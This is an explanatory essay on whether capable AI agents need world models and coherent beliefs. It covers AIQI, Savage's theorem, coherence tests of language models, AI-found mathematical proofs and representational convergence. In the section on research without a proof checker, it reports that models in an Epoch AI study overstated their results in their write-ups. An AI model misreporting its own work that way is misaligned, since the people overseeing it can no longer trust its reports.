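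If Lu and colleagues are right about realistic agents, a capable machine may accurately model the steps it relies on and model everything else poorly or not at all. This fits the networks that learned Othello, which recovered only as much of the board as was necessary to predict legal moves.

### How much a single reward requires

An agent with only one goal needs much less information. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) studies agents that collect a single kind of reward and always take the same action in a given state. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ possible policies. If we know nothing about the environment, each policy is equally likely to be the best, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an equally likely environment where another is best.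 Learning which policy is best therefore rules out all but 1/mⁿ of the possible environments, which amounts to n × log₂ m bits of information.

An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has about 95 trillion possible policies, so the best one carries about 46 bits of information. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, which leaves only about one fortieth of a bit for each. The proof covers only perfect agents that have no memory, see the full state and never choose at random.

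The original table of moves on the grid illustrates such information. Someone who knows that the table gives the shortest route to D1 can infer from "up" in B1 that a wall fills C1, since moving right would otherwise be quicker. The machine holding the table never makes this inference, so Harwood and colleagues made no claim about the form of any inner model.

### AIQI, a universal agent without a world model

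A machine with one reward can also become extremely capable without an explicit model. Until recently, every known agent proven optimal in very general environments worked like AIXI, by weighing hypotheses about its environment. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) described the first exception, AIQI, which predicts only its own returns. A return is the total reward over a certain number of future steps, with later rewards counting for less.

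At each step, AIQI goes through the following procedure:

1. For each available action, it predicts how likely each possible return is if it takes that action now and then continues as usual.
2. It calculates the average predicted return for each action.
3. It takes the action with the highest average, except that it occasionally acts at random.

AIQI's predictions come from a large collection of return-predictors, whose weights it updates by Bayes's rule. Suppose it has two predictors with equal weights, and returns are either high or low. One predictor gives a high return for going left a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2, so the combined prediction is 0.5. Both give 0.6 for going right, so AIQI normally goes right. One day it goes left at random and gets a high return. The weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the prediction for going left rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This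 is higher than the 0.6 for going right, so AIQI now normally goes left.

The main complication is delay. If a return covers the next 50 steps, AIQI can't calculate it until those steps are over. Kim and Lee solved this by inserting returns into the agent's record only at intervals at least as long as the delay. They used several sets of predictors with staggered intervals so that one set is always ready.

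For any tolerance, AIQI can provably be set up so that its expected future reward almost certainly comes within that tolerance of the best possible and stays there. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, each step's reward counts 10 per cent less than the one before, and the tolerance is 0.1. The settings in the proof then allow a random action in at most one step in 1,000, and require AIQI to predict returns over 66 steps on a scale with at least 1,000 levels.

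AIXI does not have this guarantee for tolerances below one quarter, because it never acts at random and may fail to discover something better. However, the guarantee covers only eventual performance, while the Legg–Hutter score also counts rewards an agent loses while learning, so AIQI may still score well below AIXI.

### The grain of truth

The proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning that AIQI's collection of predictors must include one that gives the correct probabilities for AIQI's returns. This is hard to arrange because the returns depend on AIQI's later actions, which depend on its predictions, which depend on the collection. The correct predictor must therefore account for the agent that is using it.

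Kim and Lee satisfied the condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that themselves consult it. No ordinary computer program can do this in general, so the full version of AIQI, like AIXI, is uncomputable. The proof therefore shows what is possible in principle but does not provide a buildable design.

A simplified version of AIQI can run on a computer. Kim and Lee compared it with a simplified AIXI at rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, a three-card form of poker, and finding a goal on a four-by-four grid. AIQI did better in all three for the same computing time because it spends none on planning. The simplified AIXI can solve these problems optimally, but only with far more computing time. The problems are very small, so the comparison doesn't indicate how the two designs would do on hard ones.

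### Why the results do not conflict

Richens and colleagues proved that a general agent must contain a model, but AIQI can be nearly optimal without one. The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of agent. The agents in the proof must do well at a new goal without further practice, whereas AIQI pursues one stream of rewards and, like the model-free learner on the grid, has to learn again from experience if the reward changes.

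Kim and Lee proved that this dependence on its own experience can mislead AIQI. Suppose AIQI learns a game with two openings by watching another player. One opening always earns 0.3. The other earns 1 if the player follows it through, but this player does so only 15 per cent of the time. AIQI learns that the second opening is worth 0.15 on average and avoids it, although it could have followed it through every time. An agent with a model of the game could work out the better strategy from the same observations.

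Someone could also design an environment that announces a new goal at intervals and rewards AIQI for reaching it. If AIQI became good at either-or goals, its choices would reveal the transition probabilities, as any other agent's would. It would then contain a world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues but still be model-free, since it never explicitly built one. Some of its return-predictors might even simulate the environment, which the definition allows.

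AIQI also has beliefs, even though it is model-free. Its prediction that "left" will probably bring a high return is a credence, because it concerns a claim about the world, is updated on evidence, and determines what AIQI does. AIQI has credences only about how much reward will follow, whereas AIXI can also derive the probability that a light will flash. AIQI's beliefs are therefore much narrower than a person's, but they are beliefs in the representational sense, and they obey the rules of probability.

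### Savage's theorem and "as if" beliefs

The idea of deriving beliefs from choices is much older than these theorems. The best-known result of this kind is a representation theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954. It applies to any agent whose preferences among possible acts satisfy certain axioms. For example, an agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must also prefer tea to water. For each such agent, there is exactly one set of probabilities under which, given a suitable scale of values, the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected value. The agent then behaves as if those probabilities were its credences.

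Savage's theorem does not require these credences to be accurate. Richens and colleagues observed that one may be able to assign a world model and a scale of values even to an agent that acts purely at random and has learned nothing. Their own theorem requires the agent to perform well instead of requiring it to satisfy Savage's axioms, so the probabilities it recovers must be close to the true ones. They also described a version closer to Savage's, in which their procedure recovers an agent's own model, true or not, if the agent does well by that model's standards. This version assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

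The philosopher Lyle Zynda objected in 2000 that Savage's probabilities are not the only way to describe the agent. Take the person with a credence of 0.75 that a restaurant is open. We could instead describe their degree of belief on a scale from 1 to 10, by multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1. This gives 7.75 for "open" and 3.25 for "closed". These numbers break the rules of probability, but if we also change the rule for combining them with values, they predict the same choices. We therefore cannot tell from the person's choices which description, if either, matches what is in their head.

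In 2011 Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued more generally that representation theorems cannot tell us what degrees of belief are. Real people often violate the axioms, and even someone who satisfied them might have degrees of belief that differ from the ones the theorem assigns. Someone who defines belief interpretively can reply that there are no further facts about belief for the theorem to get wrong. But the objection is serious for anyone who wants to use such a theorem to show that an agent has certain inner states.

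Zynda's objection applies only partly to the world-model theorems. The transition probabilities are facts about the environment and do not depend on how we describe the agent, but his objection does apply to the form in which an agent holds this information. Nayebi proved that, under certain assumptions, any two nearly perfect agents must draw the same distinctions in memory, but they can encode those distinctions differently, provided each code can be converted back into the other. One agent's code could multiply the other's values by 9 and add 1, or scramble them in any way that can be undone. Two machines could thus have the same information about a slippery floor, one as a number that programmers can find and correct, the other spread across millions of connections that are also used for other things.

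## 2026: tests of belief in language models, and the problems they solved

If Soru's conjecture of September 2026 is right, a language model that spreads its information across entangled connections can never become superhuman. Under the conjecture, a superhuman system's knowledge must consist of propositions that stay the same across wordings and languages, each with a credence that obeys the rules of probability.

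### The rule about cups and containers

The central rule is that if claim A entails claim B, the credence in A must not be higher than the credence in B. The vision system from earlier breaks this rule because it gives 0.9 to "cup" but 0.6 to "container". A bookmaker could sell the system a $1 ticket on "cup" for 90 cents and buy a $1 ticket on "container" from it for 60 cents. Whenever the cup ticket pays out, the container ticket does too, so the bookmaker gains at least 30 cents whatever the object is.

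Soru proposes to add a layer that moves a network's credences to the nearest values that obey the rules. If "nearest" means the smallest total squared change, both credences become 0.75. We can measure the error of each pair by squaring the distance of each credence from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and adding the results:

| The object is | Error of 0.9 and 0.6 | Error of 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
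| a cup | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| another container | 0.97 | 0.625 |
| not a container | 1.17 | 1.125 |

The repair reduces the error in every case, which is a good reason to remove incoherence where doing so takes little effort. This supports the conjecture less strongly, because the gain can be small and a system may perform very well without it.

Soru also requires a system to combine evidence from every case that a general claim covers. Suppose an insurer wants to know how often a class of vehicle has accidents in the rain. Some reports give only the car's model, so the system must infer the class before counting those reports. Soru argues that a language model will miss such cases because its estimate reflects how often similar sentences occurred in its training text.

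In another example, which concerns planning, someone must decide whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to get their car washed. According to Soru, leading language models often answer "walk" because the distance is short, overlooking that the car has to be there. A program with a few explicit facts about car washes would infer that the car must be moved. The example shows how explicit facts can help, but a few such mistakes do not show that larger models will keep making them.

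A language model that met Soru's requirements, even under paraphrase and translation, would refute the conjecture. But he also allows that fragments of the required organisation may already exist inside a model's weights. This makes the conjecture hard to test by results alone, because if a language model became superhuman, a defender could reply that its weights must have contained that organisation.

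### The evidence from 2024 and 2025

Soru relies on two studies of models that are now old. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of LLaMA 2 on 24 pairs of events, half about the weather and half about politics. For instance, they asked separately how likely a random day in England was to be rainy, to be cold but not rainy, and to be rainy or cold. The first two probabilities should add up to the third.

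The models' answers often broke such rules, and in the same direction as people's answers do. The larger model in each family was more coherent than the smaller one, but no model was perfectly coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a theory of human judgement in which a person draws a few mental samples of an event and blends the result with a prior guess. With eight samples and a mild pull toward one half, the average reported probability is 0.8 times the underlying one plus 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.5 for rain, 0.2 for cold without rain and 0.7 for rain or cold. The average reports are 0.5, 0.26 and 0.66. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.76.

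In this example the underlying credences are coherent, and only the reports break the rules. The models' answers fit this theory, but they fit equally well with a rival theory in which random noise distorts coherent credences. Zhu and Griffiths' results are therefore good evidence that the models stated incoherent probabilities, but weaker evidence that the models had no coherent credences to report.

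*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested how models revise their beliefs. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated traveller and then learned which one the traveller preferred. The model had to work out from these choices whether the traveller cared about price, duration, stops or departure time. Qiu and colleagues compared the models with a program that gave each of 624 possible sets of preferences a probability and updated it by Bayes's rule.

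| | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| People | 39% | 47% |

Guessing would give 33 per cent. Most of the models learned little after the first round, but people also fell far short of the Bayesian program, so the test does not distinguish the models' intelligence from people's.

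Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models to imitate the Bayesian program, including its early mistakes. The score of one, Gemma 2 9B, rose from 37 to 76 per cent after five rounds, whereas training on the correct answers raised it only to 61 per cent. The skill carried over to recommending hotels and products in a web shop. Soru replies, correctly, that such models learn to update only approximately and without explicit propositions. But the results suggest that a network can approach the behaviour of a well-ordered believer without the explicit organisation he asks for.

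### Coherence in the models of 2026

Newer models do much better on some of these tests. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven models about situations in which an important fact was hidden. In one, several newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, the Gazette, may be careful or careless. The correct probabilities are 0.258 that the Gazette is careful, 0.114 that the plant will close if it is, and 0.374 that the plant will close if it isn't. The overall probability of closure should therefore be:

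0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by only 1.5 percentage points from the figure its other answers implied, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were less consistent on some items, and remained so when Potash reworded the questions. More reasoning did not make a model more coherent.

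On translation, *OptimismBench* (2026) reports results in ten languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated a combination of two events as more likely than one of them alone in 5 per cent of the Japanese cases, and never in the other languages. Models made more errors on other tests of consistency. On questions about how an outcome depends on a dose, five recent models put their English estimates in the wrong order 28 to 33 per cent of the time.

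The best models therefore come close to coherence on short, self-contained problems, but not everywhere. None of these tests covers the rest of Soru's condition, that a model should combine evidence from all the cases a general claim applies to.

### Whether coherence improves the answers

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured both coherence and accuracy. They gave 15 models the recent returns of a company's shares and asked, one question at a time, how likely the next day's return was to fall within various ranges. They then calculated the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against the answers. One model gave probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined, which would guarantee a bookmaker a profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

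The average sure profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less. The average squared error, for which lower is better, ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. The more coherent models were usually more accurate, but only slightly. Using share prices may understate the differences in accuracy, since nobody can predict them well.

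Exact Bayesian updating can even make a model's answers worse. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that models often did better at a task when they updated by a learned rule of thumb than when the researchers calculated the exact Bayesian update from the models' probabilities. They concluded that these probabilities misrepresent the world.

Suppose a model gives a disease a probability of 0.1 and rates a symptom as ten times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it, when it is only twice as likely. Bayes's rule raises the probability to 0.53 with the mistaken ratio and to 0.18 with the correct one. A cautious rule of thumb that raised it to 0.25 would violate Bayes's rule but come much closer to the correct answer.

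This counts against the claim that success requires perfect coherence. Coherence may still become more valuable as the rest of a model's knowledge improves, because a model with accurate probabilities would gain from exact updating. This would fit the finding in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* that larger and more capable models follow Bayes's rule more closely when they update.

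### One hidden number per case

In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder tested whether an observer can predict a model's behaviour by supposing that it has a belief. This differed from checking the model's answers against the rules of probability. They represented the belief by one hidden number between 0 and 1 for each case. If the supposition is useful, this number should be enough to predict the model's answers to many different questions about the case.

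The tests used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model judged from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a secret enemy among them, and judged whether a certain player was the enemy. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

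For every case, each of nine models answered 16 prompts:

- Three asked for the probability, as a number, as one of five ranges, or in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely".
- One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient.
- Twelve asked for a decision under stated conditions, with four versions of each of three framings.

The three framings were equivalent. For example, a model might be told to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 10 per cent. It might instead have to decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient was nine times as bad as screening a healthy one, or whether to accept a bet that won nine points if the patient was sick and lost one point otherwise. Anyone who wants the best average result should say yes in all three cases if the probability is above 10 per cent.

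To connect the hidden number z to a yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder used this formula:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(z ÷ (1 − z))

Here p is the chance that the model says yes, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted for each prompt. The constant b must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If a is 2.2 and b is 1, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when z is 0.1, and it says yes 79 per cent of the time when z is 0.3. If a is 8.8 and b is 4, yes and no are still equally likely at 0.1, but the model says yes more than 99 per cent of the time at 0.3. The most capable models behaved more like the second example, with a fairly sharp threshold.

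Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on some of the cases and made predictions for others. For each new case, they inferred the hidden number from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred the number from the decisions alone and used it to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often a prediction ranks two cases in the right order when the model's real answers differ. Guessing gives a concordance of 0.5.

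Capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not improve the predictions. For the best models, the method also worked on a framing or domain that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the constants. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing, but the strongest models largely avoided this inconsistency.

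Asking a model for a probability worked almost as well as the full method. For the best models, that single number had over 90 per cent of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. Asking for it is therefore an easy way to predict what a model will do.

The hidden number can change as the model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. The preceding passage accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Two copies of one model can therefore reach different beliefs about the same patient.

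### What the hidden number leaves open

These results are strong evidence that capable language models have beliefs in the interpretive sense, at least about questions like these. They do not show that the models have beliefs in the representational sense, because the hidden number is part of the observer's statistics and nobody looked for it inside the models. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything.

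One reason for doubt is that every prompt included the full case description, so a model could react to a patient's age and blood pressure the same way 16 times without keeping any opinion about the patient in between. Someone could also write all its answers into a table like Block's, and the predictions would be just as good.

Smith and colleagues give a similar example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. Its owner can predict the whining by supposing that the dog wants to mislead them, but the dog may only have learned that whining opens the door. To tell the difference, we would have to see what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical.

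Language models sometimes reach sensible judgements in an unexpected way. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, showed 12 models sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. The models mostly recognised the oddity, and most accepted such a sentence more readily if the speaker was reading its first half aloud from a worksheet. But their written reasoning suggests that they recalled a rule about the paradox, which philosophers have discussed since the 1940s, rather than reasoning from what a speaker would believe.

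The hidden number is also weak evidence about structure, because each case gets its own number and Smolin and Wilder did not test whether a model's belief about one claim fits its beliefs about related claims. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that someone can sincerely act on beliefs that do not form a valid probability distribution. The models could therefore pass this test and still fail Soru's test.

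More capable models were more predictable, but this does not show that capability requires belief. A model that estimates the risk of disease accurately every time will give 16 answers that agree with one another because they all agree with the facts, so the agreement results from the model's skill rather than causing it. Better models also follow instructions more closely, which alone would make their decisions match a stated threshold. Finally, the nine models were all built in broadly similar ways, so even a perfect correlation among them would not show what a very different kind of machine could do.

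### Two proofs from late 2026

While researchers were testing such modest judgements, AI systems solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. One was the invariant subspace problem. When a globe turns, points on its axis stay where they are and points on the plane through its equator stay in that plane, so the axis and the plane are each an "invariant subspace" of the rotation. The problem is whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space has an invariant subspace smaller than the whole space, apart from the one that contains only zero.

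On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that proves the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no by constructing a transformation with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), published by Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. Computer proof checkers then accepted a formal version.

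OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many unknown numbers and many rules, each of which links two of the numbers so that either determines the other. If some solution obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because one correct guess determines all the numbers linked to it. But the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that, if the numbers can take enough different values, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which some solution obeys nearly all the rules from puzzles in which every solution breaks nearly all of them. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

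The proof settles how well fast programs can do at many other tasks. For example, a method from the 1990s divides a network into two groups so that the number of links between them is at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. The proof implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard. Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a proof checker, and that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

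In both cases the AI supplied the idea, and a proof checker confirmed that the proof was valid. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. It does not look for ideas or estimate how likely a theorem is to be true. It also cannot guarantee that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so people still have to check that.

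These results are poor examples of intelligence without structure. A written proof consists of separate, logically connected claims, and someone can replace a faulty step and keep the others. But the claims carry no credences, and the proof is just as valid if the system that wrote it gave the theorem a probability of 0.9 on Monday and 0.3 on Tuesday. The results are therefore harder to reconcile with Soru's demand for coherent credences than with his demand for separate propositions.

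The proofs do not refute Soru outright. He argued that superhuman forecasting, planning and science need coherent credences, and mathematics may need them less because it relies on proof. The proofs also do not show what probabilities the models would have given to related claims, so we cannot tell from them whether the models already had coherent credences.

### Research without a proof checker

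Results were much weaker on research that is harder to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested whether models could invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already encountered the method and still did not fully solve the task.

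Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents did all the engineering for two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The original researchers rejected both results.

The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because an unreleased model solved the invariant subspace problem, while Epoch AI tested models that were already public. Companies also choose which successes to announce, whereas Epoch AI reported failures on a task it had chosen. Still, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see the same pattern in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describing a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

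### Whether checking can stand in for ordered beliefs

One possible explanation for this gap is that outside checking can partly substitute for well-ordered beliefs. A system that judges its own ideas unreliably could still succeed if something else rejects the bad ones. None of these studies tested this hypothesis directly.

If one attempt in a thousand at a proof is correct, 5,000 attempts have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one correct proof, and a perfect checker will find it. The system doesn't need to identify the promising attempts itself. But if the checker also accepts 1 per cent of the wrong attempts, it will pass about five correct proofs and 50 wrong ones, so only about one accepted proof in 11 is right. In open-ended research, checks are often at least this unreliable, so the system needs good judgement about its own work. The overstated reports in Epoch AI's study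 suggest that the models lacked this judgement.

Potash's results partly fit the hypothesis. Within every model, the answers that disagreed most with the model's other answers were the least accurate, with errors two to five times as large as those of the consistent answers. A system can therefore roughly check its answers by comparing related ones, without knowing the truth. If so, coherence should matter most where no better check exists.

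A language model with incoherent credences can also produce coherent ones by writing and running a program. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models problems in which evidence arrived one piece at a time, such as classifying invented proteins from the results of experiments. Without reasoning, the models generally broke Bayes's rule. Reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities when a formula existed, and when they could also run code, they came close even without an exact formula. But reasoning alone was enough for the simpler problems, so tools explain only part of the improvement.

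A checker cannot replace knowledge of the subject. The possible five-page texts far outnumber even the conversations in Block's table, so no system could find a proof by trying texts at random, however good the checker is. The model must already contain a lot of information about which ideas are likely to work, and many people would call this information beliefs. At most, checking makes it less important that those beliefs are coherent and that the system can identify which ones are reliable.

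Checking proofs may also move the structure elsewhere instead of removing it. Each theorem in a library of checked proofs is a separate claim that is logically consistent with the others and can guide later proofs. Someone who counts the model, the checker and the library as one machine could say it has a structured belief system, much of it outside the neural network.

The gap may have another explanation. When a program can check answers automatically, developers can reward a model for millions of correct ones during training. The model may then develop more coherent beliefs about mathematics than about research, and succeed because of them. To separate the two explanations, researchers could measure how coherent several models' beliefs are on one subject, then give the models the same problems with and without a reliable checker. If the less coherent models did worse only without the checker,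 that would support the idea that checking can substitute for coherence. If they did worse in both conditions, the second explanation would be more plausible.

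## The dispute over whether machine minds must resemble human ones

The claim that a machine's mind must resemble a person's can mean that a machine needs human-like structure to solve problems, human-like abilities to count as intelligent, or human-like inner states to count as having beliefs. One of these claims can be true while another is false. A machine could solve every problem by methods no person uses and still have beliefs, or copy human thinking closely and be bad at most problems. Experiments can help settle what it takes to solve problems, but what counts as intelligence or belief also depends on how we define those words.

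### Whether shared problems force shared structure

Researchers can now test a version of McCarthy's remark that a Martian would need an intellect structured like ours. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same way of representing the world. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the world, and better networks supposedly recover more of the world itself.

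"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that different networks come to represent the world in similar ways, mainly because every task rules out some representations, leaving fewer for a network that has to do many tasks. Larger networks are also better at finding the best of those that remain, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* gives the example of a network that sees only numbers between −1 and 1 and must learn to remove the minus sign, so that −0.5 and 0.5 both give 0.5. An endless zigzag that falls to 0 and rises to 1 fits these examples equally well. The number 2 distinguishes the two rules, since removing the sign gives 2 and the zigzag gives 0. But two machines that pass this test may still work differently inside, as one may drop the sign while the other squares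 the number and takes the square root.

Requiring a machine to solve more problems therefore limits what it must compute, but not how it does so. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that networks with the same answers could differ inside, and they explain why large networks would not by citing a tendency toward simple solutions. That tendency may depend on the kind of network and its training, so it is weak evidence about all possible machines.

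They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some networks learn to tell whether two things, a and b, occurred close together. The best network of this kind measures their similarity, apart from a constant, as:

similarity = ln(P(a and b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b)))

Suppose 10 per cent of scenes contain snow, 2 per cent contain a sled and 1 per cent contain both. By chance, only 0.2 per cent would contain both, so the ratio of actual to chance is 5 and the similarity, its natural logarithm, is about 1.6. A network that learns from photographs and one that learns from captions will arrive at the same similarity if the captions record everything in the photographs. But if writers leave out "snow" in half the scenes that contain both, because the sled already suggests it, the ratio in the captions is only about 2.6.

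The argument therefore requires that no information be lost, which Huh and colleagues accept is unrealistic. For example, words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to see how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

### Tests of convergence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on many tasks represented images in similar ways, while the weak ones varied more. They also compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision network represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption. The score is the share of the ten that match, which would be about 0.01 by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Better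 language models generally had higher scores, but the highest was only 0.16, and they left open whether this was a strong or a weak result.

Some other measures of similarity rise simply because networks get bigger. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by shuffling the captions to see what score unrelated data would produce. For one measure that compares the whole arrangement of the data, the correction reduced the correlation with a language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Better networks are therefore more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

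Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even that agreement is coarse. With only 1,024 pictures, two networks may pick the same neighbour because the collection contains nothing closer. With millions, a vision network may match a photograph of a car with another car at the same angle, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million, the score for agreement between vision and language networks on ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

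Agreement between vision and language networks remained stable when it was measured using the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. The networks thus share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing information does not fully explain the difference. Koepke and colleagues compare the networks to animals with different senses, such as bats, which perceive their surroundings through echoes.

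They also found that agreement with vision networks stopped rising as the newest language models improved on tests of reasoning and knowledge. But Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend continues if the captions are informative. Across 21 language models given detailed captions, agreement with a vision network had a correlation of 0.66 with scores on a general knowledge exam. The correlation was still 0.59 when they cut the captions to a tenth of their length. For school science questions it was 0.73, but for mathematical word problems it was not significant. Resemblance therefore seems to be related more to knowledge of the visible world than to problem solving in general.

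These studies contradict one another less than their titles suggest. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that they use similarity measures of different strength and different numbers of samples and neighbours. Two networks can easily be similar by a weak measure but not by a strong one.

The evidence on resemblance to people is less direct. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which networks' responses partly match brain activity, and suggest that brains and machines face the same problem of extracting structure from images and sounds. But they also cite evidence that this match depends heavily on the training data, and people took most of the photographs and wrote most of the sentences that networks learn from. Researchers also often try to imitate human reasoning, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, so machines may come to resemble us even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

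*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks have become more alike but rejects the further claim that they are converging on a model of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling test makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not show whether the similarity reflects facts about the world or only people's habits in describing it. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) adds that most of this research concerns images and text. Researchers have hardly studied convergence in models that predict the results of actions, although planning depends on such predictions.

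The pair of networks that draw the same skull is still the clearest evidence that many designs can work. Kumar and colleagues compare the disorganised network to "spaghetti code", a program that works despite being full of copied fragments and special cases. Defenders of convergence can reply that their argument is about machines that do many tasks, while these networks each draw one picture. Huh and colleagues allow that a machine with one narrow purpose might use shortcuts unrelated to reality.

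This reply is fair, but it does not show that general machines must be organised like people. The theorems on world models cover general agents but do not specify how those agents must be organised. The experiments show that networks trained on human data tend to share some broad categories, but not that a network would solve fewer problems if it divided up the world differently.

### Whether a very capable alien machine would count as intelligent

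A hypothetical machine cannot see or hear and exchanges only strings of symbols with the outside world, but it proves theorems, designs engines and finds new drugs better than any person. Legg and Hutter's formula would give it a high score if it also did well in many other environments, but it would probably fail Turing's game at once.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They use a theory of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results, and divide intelligence into ten areas worth 10 per cent each:

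- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

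The symbol machine could score at most 80 per cent, however many drugs it discovered, because it would fail the visual and auditory tests. The same limit would apply to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, yet she graduated from college in 1904 and few people would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. The listed areas are therefore better seen as typical of human intelligence than as necessary for any intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues could accept this, since they set out to define human-level AI rather than every form of high capability.

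Their best argument for using a human list is that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also worry that a machine may use "compensatory strategies", which hide a missing ability behind a different one. For example, a model that cannot store new memories may reread a long transcript before every answer. This works until the transcript becomes too long, and an overall score might not reveal the weakness.

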